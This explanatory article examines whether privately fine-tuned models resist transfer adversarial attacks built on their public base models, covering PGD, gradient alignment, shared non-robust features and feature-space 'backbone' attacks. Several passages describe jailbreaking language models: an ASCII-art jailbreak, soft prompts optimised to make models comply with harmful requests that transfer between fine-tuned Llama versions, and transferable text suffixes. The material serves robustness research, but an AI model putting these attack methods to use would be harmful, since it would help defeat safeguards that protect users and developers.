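# Do specialised models resist adversarial attacks built on the public models they come from?

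## Adversarial inputs, public base models and private specialised models

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine learning model gets it wrong, while a person would still interpret it correctly. Researchers have built such inputs for image classifiers, speech recognisers and language models. Attackers can build them most easily when they have the model's weights (the numbers set by training), because they can then calculate which small changes to the input most increase the model's error.

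Many deployed systems use a public model that an organisation has downloaded and trained further on its own data. The organisation keeps the new weights private, but an attacker can still get the original public model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns that organisations become more vulnerable as they come to rely on pre-trained models, though its warning covers tampered components as well as adversarial inputs.

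The public model is the *base model*, $f_b$, and the private model derived from it is the *specialised model*, which is the *target*, $f_t$, of the attack. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker builds an adversarial input on a *surrogate*, $f_s$, and gives it to the target unchanged. The surrogate may be the base model itself or another model that the attacker has trained. The practical questions are how often transfer attacks succeed and whether a target that seems to resist them really does.

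### An image, a recording and a prompt

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known image example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled correctly, and shifted its pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest change an 8-bit image file can record. The photograph looked the same to the eye, but GoogLeNet now labelled it a gibbon with high confidence.

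In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked Mozilla's version of the speech-to-text system DeepSpeech. They took 100 recordings, picked ten wrong sentences at random for each, and in every case found a nearly identical waveform that DeepSpeech transcribed exactly as the wrong sentence. The added noise was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, roughly the difference between a quiet room and a person talking. They had the model's weights and fed it the files directly, without playing them through a loudspeaker.

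Carlini and Wagner's attack was *targeted*, meaning that the attacker chooses the wrong answer. An *untargeted* attack accepts any wrong answer. They thought untargeted attacks on speech were mostly uninteresting, because a misspelt word is no use to an attacker. That seems right for a single misspelling, but less so for an attack that makes the transcript useless. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) aims for that kind of damage and measures it by *word error rate*: the number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to correct the output, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The rate can exceed 100%. If a recogniser turns a four-word command into ten wrong words, correcting the output takes four substitutions and six deletions, so the rate is 250%.

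Attackers of language models often want a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets the model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse. In an example from NIST, a chatbot refused a harmful request in plain English but supplied the information when the forbidden word was drawn in ASCII art. That change is easy to see, so "adversarial" doesn't imply an imperceptible change for text, as it often does for images.

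### Maximising the loss

Training lowers a model's *loss*, a number that is large when the output is far from the correct one, by adjusting the weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to raise the loss. For an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the *perturbation budget*, the largest change the attacker may make. For speech, the loss covers the whole transcript, so that one perturbation can spread errors over many words.

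The panda attack found a rough solution to this problem in a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows which direction to move each pixel to raise the loss, and moved every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in that direction. They called this the fast gradient sign method. Such tiny changes are enough because their effects add up across many inputs. In a linear unit with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, they change the output by $\epsilon m n$, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs.

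*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps and looks at the gradient afresh before each one. (The name is a relic of minimisation; the attack climbs.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool. Its update is

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x_k + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x_k), y)\right)\right)$$

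and it runs as follows:

1. Start at the clean input $x$, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current input.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move each pixel or audio sample by a small step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Project back onto the allowed region: the operation $\Pi_\epsilon$ replaces any point that has left the budget with the nearest point inside it.
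5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps and return the last input.

With a budget of 0.03 per pixel and a step of 0.01, a pixel whose gradient stays positive rises from 0.50 to 0.53 in three steps, and the projection keeps it there on the fourth.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst input. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with higher loss could exist. PGD also fails under gradient masking, when adversarial inputs still exist but the model's gradients no longer lead to them.

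In a transfer attack, the $f$ in these formulas is the surrogate. PGD then raises the surrogate's loss without using the target's, so any drop in the target's performance is a side effect.

### Measuring the budget

Most work on images measures the perturbation with one of three norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, and the $\ell_0$ "norm" is the number of pixels changed. Whether a budget is large or small depends on the data. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed 0.007 on photographs but 0.25 on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They argued that this was fair because almost all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper.

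For speech the natural scale is loudness. Carlini and Wagner compare the peak of the noise with the peak of the recording, in decibels. Nafez and colleagues require a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 decibels, and they enforce it by limiting every audio sample:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \sqrt{P(x)/10^{2.7}}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the recording's mean power. The bound is about 4.5% of the recording's root-mean-square amplitude, so it allows larger changes to a loud recording than to a quiet one. Their 27 decibels can't be compared directly with Carlini and Wagner's 31, because the first is based on mean power and the second on peaks.

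Text has no equivalent of a small change to a pixel's value. An attacker can instead swap words while trying to keep the meaning, or append a string to the prompt. The length allowed for that string roughly limits how much the attacker can change.

### What the attacker can get at

An attacker who has the target model's weights can run PGD on it directly, which is called a *white-box attack*. In principle, an attacker with less knowledge can't do more damage within the same budget, so weaker attacks are compared against white-box results.

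In a *query attack*, someone who sees only the target's outputs sends inputs and adjusts them based on the results. A full list of class probabilities helps the attacker more than a label alone. Fees or rate limits may cap the number of queries, although NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000.

An attacker who has only the base model $f_b$ runs PGD on it and sends the result to the target. Nafez and colleagues study this attack and allow no queries to the target while the attacker builds the perturbation. They also consider an attacker who knows the defence and fine-tunes a surrogate from the same base model, but on different data.

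An attacker without a related model has to find or train a surrogate independently, or train a substitute to imitate the target's answers. For transfer attacks, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) assumes that the target's training data are available, an assumption that fits poorly when an organisation's data are private. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) says that an attacker who trains on their own data "relies somewhat on luck".

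Papers use "black-box" for several of these situations. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues use it for an attacker who sees the target's outputs. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) uses it the same way and calls an attacker with no access "blind". *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) applies "black-box" to an attacker who cannot query the target and trains a surrogate on similar data, and Nafez and colleagues apply it to one who has the base model's weights. NIST also has a "gray-box" category for partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters. The attacker with the base model seems to belong there. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses separate names for query-based and zero-query transfer attacks.

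This confusion has distorted results. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by what each one assumes. They found papers that claimed to beat earlier attacks but had given those attacks less access than their own. Some of these claims failed when both attacks had the same access. The scheme includes public pre-trained surrogates and grades them by how much their training data overlap with the target's. This grading doesn't capture how closely a base model is related to the target, whose weights usually started as a copy of the base model's.

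### How organisations specialise a base model

In *full fine-tuning*, the organisation copies the base model's weights and continues training on its own data, allowing every weight to change. Nafez and colleagues note that organisations fine-tune public speech recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper, especially for languages with less training data.

A method that needs less computation freezes the base model and trains only a *new output layer*. The frozen layers turn an input into a list of internal values, called features, and the new layer is trained to use them for the new task. This method was already in use when research on adversarial examples in deep networks began. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained a car detector on the frozen features of a network that had learned from about 10 million YouTube images, then made the detector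 miss cars by adding small perturbations to the images.

*Adapters* are small trainable additions to a frozen model. The best known is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses $W + BA$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many, and training changes only those. The organisation can add $BA$ into $W$ after training, so the finished model can have the same structure as a fully fine-tuned one.

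*Compression* makes a model smaller or faster and may involve no new task. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning removes weights that seem to matter little. Distillation trains a smaller model to reproduce the larger one's outputs, so it may inherit the larger model's behaviour without any of its weights.

The share of weights that changed is only a rough guide to how much of $f_b$ remains in $f_t$. A small adapter can change a model's behaviour considerably, while full fine-tuning with a few small steps may change each weight only slightly.

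### The discovery of transfer, and two expectations

Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" and found that such examples transfer. They had expected the exact perturbation to be an accident of one training run. To test this, they split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained small networks on each half. They then altered the test images just enough that one network, the surrogate, misclassified all of them, and tested the other networks on these images. In a second round, they enlarged the same perturbations from an average size of about 0.06 to 0.1.

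| Network that receives the images | Errors on clean images | Errors at minimal size | Errors after enlargement | Errors under random noise of size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different layer sizes, same training half | 2.1% | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| Same layer sizes, other training half | 2.1% | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

The middle columns show *transfer rates*, the share of adversarial inputs built on the surrogate that also succeed on the target. These rates are calculated over the whole test set, including the roughly 2% of images that the second network misclassified even without a perturbation. With minimal perturbations, the transfer rate between networks trained on different halves of the data was 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. Larger perturbations raised the transfer rate to 43%, while noise still had almost no effect. A transfer rate therefore means little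 unless the perturbation size is also reported.

Goodfellow and colleagues also found that different models often make the same mistake. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that models trained for the same task learn similar functions.

This can support opposite expectations about a specialised model. According to Nafez and colleagues, organisations that keep their weights private assume that this gives some protection. The attacker cannot compute the target's gradients, and further training has moved the target's decision boundaries by an unknown amount. The fall from 26.2% to 5.9% is at least consistent with new training data being able to weaken an attack tuned closely to another model.

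A fine-tuned model might instead be expected to inherit its base model's weaknesses. Some attacks transferred between Szegedy's networks even though the networks were trained separately. A fine-tuned model has much more in common with its base, because it starts training from the base's weights and usually keeps the same architecture and input processing. Ordinary fine-tuning data contain no adversarial inputs, so fine-tuning does not directly train the model to remove the old weaknesses. The early experiments could not settle whether weaknesses are inherited, because they tested transfer only between networks that were not derived from one another.

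## Why an attack on one model works on another

A transfer attack can succeed only if the same small changes to an input raise the loss of both the surrogate and the target.

### The rise in the target's loss

For a small perturbation, the target's loss changes almost linearly. Write $g_t$ for the target's input gradient, $\nabla_x L(f_t(x), y)$, and $g_s$ for the surrogate's. Then

$$L(f_t(x+\delta), y) \approx L(f_t(x), y) + \delta \cdot g_t$$

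so the loss rises by roughly the inner product of the perturbation and the target's gradient. The attacker doesn't know $g_t$ and has to choose $\delta$ using $g_s$. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the best choice on the surrogate is a step of length $\epsilon$ along $g_s$, which is $\delta = \epsilon\, g_s / \|g_s\|$. Substituting this into the inner product gives

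$$\Delta L_t \approx \epsilon\, \|g_t\| \cos\theta, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{g_s \cdot g_t}{\|g_s\|\,\|g_t\|}$$

The cosine is the *gradient alignment* of the two models, and $\|g_t\|$ measures how sensitive the target is to its input. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out. A white-box attacker would step along $g_t$ itself and raise the loss by $\epsilon \|g_t\|$, so the alignment is the fraction of the white-box damage that the transfer attack achieves. Demontis, Melis and colleagues derived this result in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*

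A similar ratio holds for the fast gradient sign method, where the budget limits the change to each pixel. Suppose the two gradients agree in sign on pixels that account for 80% of the target's total absolute gradient. Those pixels contribute 80% of the white-box damage and the others subtract 20%, so the transferred attack does 60% of the white-box damage.

Even a low alignment can help an attacker. For a photograph with 150,000 input values, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.0026, which helps explain why random noise barely affected Szegedy's networks. An alignment of 0.1 is nearly forty times larger.

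### Two targets that pass the same test

The formula is exact for a linear classifier. Suppose the target computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ and answers correctly while the score is positive. The score at the clean input, called the *margin*, is 1.0, and the weight vector $w$ has length 2. The attacker can move the input a Euclidean distance of at most 0.6. A white-box attack lowers the score by $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$, to −0.2, and succeeds.

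If the attacker has only a base model whose alignment with the target is 0.8, the attack lowers the score by $0.6 \times 2 \times 0.8 = 0.96$, to 0.04, and fails. In two dimensions, if the target's weights are $w = (2, 0)$ and the base's weights point along $(0.8, 0.6)$, the attacker moves the input by $(-0.48, -0.36)$. Only the movement of 0.48 along the first axis affects the target. An adversarial input still exists at a distance of $1.0 / 2 = 0.5$, within the budget of 0.6.

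If a target has the same margin and alignment but weights of length 0.8, even the white-box attack lowers its score by only 0.48.

| | Weight norm 2 | Weight norm 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest adversarial input | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Score after the transfer attack | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| Score after the white-box attack | −0.20 | 0.52 |
| Passes the transfer test | Yes | Yes |
| Robust at a budget of 0.6 | No | Yes |

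Someone who records only whether the transfer attack succeeded can't tell these targets apart. The more sensitive target owes its result to the attacker's choice of direction, and it would fail against a surrogate with an alignment of 0.84 or against the same surrogate with a budget of 0.63. More generally, a target with margin $m$ resists the transfer attack without being robust whenever

$$\epsilon\,\|w\| \cos\theta < m < \epsilon\,\|w\|$$

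The lower the alignment, the wider this range, and so the less a failed transfer attack reveals about robustness.

How well a model resists an attack depends on the margin divided by the weight norm, which is the distance to the decision boundary. The weight norm alone isn't enough to judge resistance, because multiplying a model's score by ten makes both the margin and the norm ten times larger but leaves every answer unchanged.

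An attacker may also be able to improve the alignment. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), a paper on attacking multimodal language models, treats the surrogate's gradient as a mixture of a component shared with other models and one specific to the surrogate. The specific component lies mostly in the high frequencies, the fine detail that changes from pixel to pixel. In the two-dimensional example, it corresponds to the wasted movement along the second axis. If the attacker could filter it out completely, the alignment would rise from 0.8 to 1 and the failed attack would succeed, but real filters can't separate the two components that cleanly. *Exploiting Pre-Trained Models and Low-Frequency Preference for Cost-Effective Transfer-based Attack* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also splits the obstacles to transfer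 into two parts: one that depends on the perturbation, which the attacker can reduce, and an intrinsic difference between the models, which the attacker can't change. It uses free public models as surrogates and reports strong attacks in seven domains.

### Surrogates with unstable losses

Deep networks aren't linear, and an attack such as PGD takes many steps, so it may climb to a peak in the surrogate's loss that exists only because of the surrogate's particular training examples. The target may have no peak there.

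To capture this, Demontis and colleagues added a third factor to alignment and sensitivity: the variability of the surrogate's loss. They imagine training the surrogate again and again on fresh samples from the same source and measure the variance of its loss at a given input:

$$V(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_D\left[L(f_s(x),y)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}_D\left[L(f_s(x),y)\right]^2$$

The average is over training sets $D$. A high value means the loss depends heavily on which examples were sampled.

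The researchers tested the three factors on classifiers that separate handwritten eights from nines. They trained the target and the surrogate on separate sets of 5,900 images each, and repeated everything ten times. For each learning method they trained one model with strong regularisation, which pushes it towards a smooth function, and one that could fit the data more freely. The smoother models had less variable losses and made better surrogates on average. Cutting the surrogate's training data to a fifth made little difference. As targets, the smoother models had smaller input gradients and resisted white-box attacks better than the less regularised models of the same type.

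Gradient alignment also tracked the ratio of the target's error under transfer attack to its error under white-box attack, as the formula implies. The main findings held for a detector of malicious Android apps, where the attacker could add features to an app but not remove any. Sensitivity was comparable only between models trained by the same method. One logistic classifier had the largest input gradients in the digit experiment but was not the most vulnerable model, which makes sense because the scale of the score is partly arbitrary.

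These surrogates and targets were small and trained separately. A specialised model may keep some of the peaks that are specific to its base model. If so, attacking it would be easier than the variance across independent training runs suggests.

### Where the linear approximation breaks down

The first-order formula ignores curvature. If the gradient of the score changes by at most $C$ per unit of distance, the linear estimate can be wrong by up to $C\epsilon^2/2$. In the example with a budget of 0.6, that is $0.18C$. The transfer attack failed by 0.04, so a curvature of about 0.22 could reverse the result. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) relies on a bound of this kind to prove that its attack improves on an older one, and the proof covers only a single gradient step.

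Recent measurements suggest that alignment at the clean image can be a poor predictor of how a longer attack turns out. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) examined which images had a different outcome on the target model when they were randomly resized during the attack. Alignment at the clean image did not help predict this for any of the eight pairs of models tested, but alignment averaged over the attack's ten steps was modestly associated with it for all eight. An attack can start in a direction that the two models share and later leave it, or the reverse.

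*Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) also found no significant correlation between clean-point alignment and damage to the target (Spearman's ρ = 0.20, p = 0.70). This result is weaker evidence against the formula because the researchers later concluded that the pattern of damage they were trying to explain was an artefact of how they had fitted a surrogate. But their attacks also affected two models whose alignment with the surrogates was no better than random, which a first-order measure can't account for.

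A small input gradient, or none, doesn't guarantee that a small change to the input is harmless. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks built on other models fooled random forests that read digits, even though a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, has no useful input gradient. One tree checked whether a pixel's value exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

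### Shared adversarial directions

The formula does not explain why separately trained models would have aligned gradients. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) looked for an answer in the shape of the region that contains adversarial inputs. They asked how many mutually perpendicular perturbations of a given length would fool one model, and how many of those would also fool another.

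Their method relies on a fact about gradients. If a perturbation needs at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the greatest possible effect to succeed, at most $1/\alpha^2$ perpendicular directions, rounded down, can work. In the linear example, the white-box attack needs 1.0 out of a possible 1.2, so $\alpha$ is 0.83 and only one direction works. With a budget five times the minimum, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and 25 directions work. The "dimension" of an adversarial region therefore depends on the budget as well as the model.

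On MNIST, with a generous Euclidean budget of 5 (an average of about 0.18 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1), they obtained these results:

| Surrogate and target | Directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the target | Random points in the spanned region that fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected networks | 44.28 | 24.87 | 89% |
| Convolutional networks | 15.18 | 2.24 | 63% |

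The counts are averages over inputs. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, shared far fewer directions than the fully connected pair. An ordinary one-step attack also transferred between them less often, about 68% of the time, compared with 94% for the fully connected pair. These rates cover only images that both models had classified correctly and whose altered versions fooled the surrogate.

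Tramèr and colleagues then measured how far apart the models' decision boundaries were. For one pair of networks, the nearest boundary along the adversarial direction lay on average 1.64 from the clean image, while the gap between the two networks' boundaries was only 0.32. An attack that goes a little beyond the surrogate's boundary will therefore usually cross the target's as well. This would explain why Szegedy's perturbations transferred much better when enlarged. When the target had gone through an early form of adversarial training, the gap grew to 0.63, still far too small to stop an attack with a budget of 5. The gaps were much larger for attacks built on a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier.

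Measurements like these show that the boundaries are close but don't explain why. A simpler experiment pointed to the data as a cause. The researchers took models that distinguish threes from sevens and, without using a surrogate, shifted each digit towards the average image of the other class. This cut a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39% and a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network's accuracy fell less, from 99.9% to 76%. If a direction in the data separates the classes, different models are likely to use it, and their gradients will partly line up along it.

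Attacks don't always transfer between two accurate but vulnerable models. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pixel values. When trained on images of threes and sevens, both were over 98% accurate, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The researchers then marked two central pixels in every image, giving them the same sign in sevens and opposite signs in threes. The product of the two pixels now identified the digit perfectly, but only the quadratic model could use it.

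After this change, both models were accurate, but each could still be fooled by a different small perturbation. Flipping the sign of one marked pixel changes the product but does not affect the linear model. The ordinary gradient attack on the linear model had no effect on the quadratic one. To fool both models, the attacker had to combine the two perturbations.

The dataset is artificial, but the same thing could happen when an organisation specialises a model. If the new data contain a fragile cue that the base model never used, the specialised model may acquire a weakness that the base doesn't have. Attacks built on the base would not reveal it.

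### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned the role of the data into a general theory. They define a *feature* as any function $h$ that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta$:

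$$\mathbb{E}[y\,h(x)] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} y\,h(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A *non-robust feature* predicts the label on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make it predict the wrong label with a change too small for a person to notice. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, so separately trained models are likely to learn many of the same non-robust features.

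To show that such features exist, the researchers made a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. They took images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and altered each one slightly so that a standard network assigned it to another class. They then labelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat", with only the adversarial perturbation connecting it to cats.

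New networks trained on these images reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs when the researchers had picked the false classes at random. Guessing would give about 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. In a harder version, all images from a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the false class. In a published response, Gabriel Goh found that robust features that leaked into the perturbations could explain a small part of the accuracy in the random version. They can't explain the accuracy in the harder version, where robust features are misleading.

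In a further test, Ilyas and colleagues linked this learning to transfer by training five architectures on the mislabelled images, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50 network. When trained normally, the architectures that had learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks built on ResNet-50. Five architectures is a small sample, and the correlation could have other causes. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations designed not to transfer, and networks could not learn a good classifier from them, which also supports the link.

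Nakkiran's result also limits the theory because it means some adversarial examples don't rely on useful features. These examples matter less for transfer, since they are the least likely to work on another model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) criticises the theory but accepts that it explains transfer well.

According to this theory, a specialised model would resist attacks that exploit its base model's fragile features if it stopped using those features. Fine-tuning may lead it to drop some that are useless for the new task, but is unlikely to remove those that still help.

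### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

As well as sharing the features in their data, a base model and its descendant may store information in the same way. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains when this matters. It distinguishes attacks in *data space*, which change the input, from attacks in *representation space*, which directly change the list of numbers that a layer inside the model produces.

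The argument starts with a model $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi$ turns the input into $H$ internal values and $w$ combines them into an output. A second model uses $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ in place of $\phi(x)$ and $Q^{\top}w$ in place of $w$, for some invertible matrix $Q$. The matrices cancel, so the two models give the same output for every input. Any change to the input therefore affects both outputs in the same way.

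A change $r$ to the internal values is different. It shifts the first model's output by $w \cdot r$ and the other model's by $w \cdot (Qr)$. Suppose $Q$ is a random rotation, possibly with a reflection, and the attacker chooses the best $r$ for the first model, which points along $w$. The share of the damage that carries over is

$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\|w\|^2}$$

The share of the damage that carries over is again the cosine between two gradients, now taken with respect to the internal values. Its average is zero, and the attack is as likely to help the other model as to harm it. The cosine's typical size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$, where $H$ is the number of values in the layer. For a layer with 4,096 values, that is about 1.2% of the original damage. The chance that the effect on the other model, helpful or harmful, reaches a tenth of the original damage is below three in a billion.

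Gupta and colleagues looked for the same contrast in trained networks by training ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Perturbations of the input worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the other classifiers as on the source model. Perturbations of internal layers transferred little or not at all, with occasional success at the earliest layer they tried. Raising the budget strengthened the internal attacks on the source model but did not improve transfer.

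The experiments on language models used *soft prompts*, each made of 80 vectors placed directly before the numerical form of the user's text. These vectors need not correspond to real words. They were optimised to make one model comply with harmful requests, but almost never worked when inserted into separately developed models of the same internal width. Jailbreaks written in ordinary text, however, do transfer between language models.

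The distinction between inputs and internal representations is less clear for models that accept both images and text. Two earlier studies failed to transfer image jailbreaks between such models, even though an image is an input. Gupta and colleagues explain this by treating the image as a change to the language model's internal state, because a separately trained component translates it into that model's internal values. Two results give this explanation some support. Attacks optimised after the translation step did transfer, and text suffixes optimised on two of these models worked on others, although success ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the target. However, calling an image a representation after the fact makes the theory easier to defend. It seems clearer to say that an attack transfers to the extent that the two models process the signal alike from the point where the perturbation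 enters.

### Models with a common starting point

Fine-tuning changes a model's internal values little, so $Q$ in the notation above starts as the identity matrix and may stay close to it. Gupta and colleagues tested this on 13 versions of a Llama model with about 3 billion weights, fine-tuned on three datasets for up to 800 steps. Soft prompts now transferred consistently, even between versions fine-tuned on different data, and in many cases they succeeded as often as on the model they came from. The internal values of any two versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

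Another similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, was above 0.99 for the related versions but also reached 0.99 for some unrelated pairs. This is to be expected if the coordinates matter, because the measure ignores rotations, and a rotation is enough to defeat an attack on internal values.

The result is evidence that a short run of private fine-tuning doesn't hide the base model's internal coordinates. It is weaker evidence about a long run on very different data. The soft prompts' results also varied erratically from one optimisation to the next, and Gupta and colleagues accept that their similarity measures are heuristics that may not predict transfer. An outsider can't normally insert vectors into someone else's model, so the experiment doesn't describe an attack that most deployed systems face.

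Gupta and colleagues suggest that randomly permuting a model's weights could defend against attacks on its representations. An organisation could reorder the internal coordinates of its specialised model in this way without changing any output. But because the model would still respond identically to every input, by their own proof the change would not protect it against an altered image, recording or prompt.

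Shared internal values don't guarantee aligned input gradients either. If an organisation keeps $\phi$ unchanged but trains a new output layer, replacing $w_b$ with $w_t$, the input gradients of the two scores are $J^{\top}w_b$ and $J^{\top}w_t$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\phi$. If $J$ were the identity, with $w_b = (1, 0)$ and $w_t = (0.6, 0.8)$, the alignment would be only 0.6 even though the models share every feature. An attack aimed at the base's original task would then be 40% weaker on the target. Feature attacks avoid depending on the old output layer by looking for inputs that push $\phi(x)$ far from its clean value.

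## Attacks on the features that base and specialised model share

Specialising a model often changes the answers it can give. A base model may sort photographs into 1,000 everyday categories, while the specialised model sorts them into 37 breeds of cat and dog. An attacker can alter a photograph of a dog so that the base model labels it "sofa", but the specialised model has neither a "dog" nor a "sofa" label and may still name the right breed. Many base models have no labels at all. Their developers train them by *self-supervision*, on tasks made from the images themselves, such as restoring the colours of a greyscale photograph. These models output a list of features, so the attacker has no wrong label to aim for.

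*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) points out that fine-tuning can also undo an attack by moving a decision boundary. Suppose one feature separates two classes, with the clean image at 1.0 and the base model's boundary at 0.5. An attack that lowers the feature to 0.4 fools the base model, but if fine-tuning moves the boundary to 0.2, the fine-tuned model still classifies the image correctly. Lowering the feature to −1 would fool both models, so the attacker is better off pushing the features as far as the perturbation budget allows.

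The method in that paper adds the same noise pattern to every image, disturbing the image's high-frequency texture. Such changes mostly fail to fool unrelated models, but they may work better against a specialised model, which can inherit its base model's peculiarities.

### The backbone attack

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, proposed a simple feature attack on image classifiers. They call the base model a "backbone" and the method a *backbone attack*. If $\phi_b(x)$ is the list of features that the base model computes for an image $x$, the attacker maximises

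$$L(x, \tilde{x}) = 1 - \cos\left(\phi_b(x), \phi_b(\tilde{x})\right)$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the altered image. The loss is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite. The attack is PGD with this loss in place of the usual one:

1. Run the clean image through the base model and store its features as a fixed reference.
2. Add random noise within the budget $\epsilon$ to the image.
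3. Compute the features of the altered image and their cosine loss against the reference.
4. Take a PGD step on that loss, keeping the image within the budget and its pixels within the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times, then send the image to the target.

The attack needs the random noise, although the pseudocode makes it optional. The loss is at its minimum at the clean image, where its gradient is zero, so without the noise the first step would have no direction.

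The attacker needs no labels, no knowledge of the target's task and no queries, but the attack may turn the features in a direction that does not change the target's prediction. Suppose the clean features are $(3, 4)$ and the attack turns them to $(-4, 3)$, a loss of 1. If the target's weights for the correct class are $(0.6, 0.8)$, the score for that class falls from 5 to 0. If the weights are $(-0.6, 0.8)$, the score rises from 1.4 to 4.8. With many classes, a large turn will probably lift some wrong class above the right one, but the loss does not guarantee this.

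### Testing 352 specialised models

Arakelyan and colleagues tested the attack on models they specialised themselves. They took 21 public backbones, covering five architectures and nine self-supervised training methods, and trained them on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of small photographs in 100 classes), Oxford-IIIT Pets and Oxford Flowers-102. For each dataset, they added either one or three new output layers, then either trained only those layers or fine-tuned all the weights. The study includes 352 models.

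Each model served in turn as the target, and the other models from the same backbone served as surrogates. A surrogate that differed from the target in dataset, training mode or number of added layers represented an attacker who knew the base model but had guessed that detail wrongly. Sixteen models per backbone make 240 ordered pairs, or 5,040 across the 21 backbones, and repeating these with several attacks would account for the roughly 20,000 comparisons the researchers report.

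Attack success fell furthest below the white-box level when the attacker guessed the training mode wrong. Guessing the wrong dataset had the next largest effect, and guessing the wrong number of added layers hardly mattered. Attacks from related surrogate models came close to white-box success when only the target's output layers were new. They were much weaker against fully fine-tuned targets, where knowing more about how the target was built barely helped. The backbone attack did better than attacks from almost all of these surrogates, and it worked on both kinds of target.

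This last result makes sense because PGD on a fine-tuned surrogate uses part of its budget on an output layer that the target doesn't share, while the backbone attack uses all of it on the features.

The size of the effects is harder to determine. Arakelyan and colleagues took their attack settings from earlier transfer studies without stating $\epsilon$, and they present the main results as charts of average differences from white-box success. They also give average transfer rates for each backbone and dataset, but they calculate these over the target's whole test set, so images that the target already misclassified count as successes. The averages below are over the 21 backbones.

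| Dataset | Lowest backbone | Average | Highest backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48% | 63% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64% | 80% | 99% |
| Oxford Flowers-102 | 25% | 29% | 50% |
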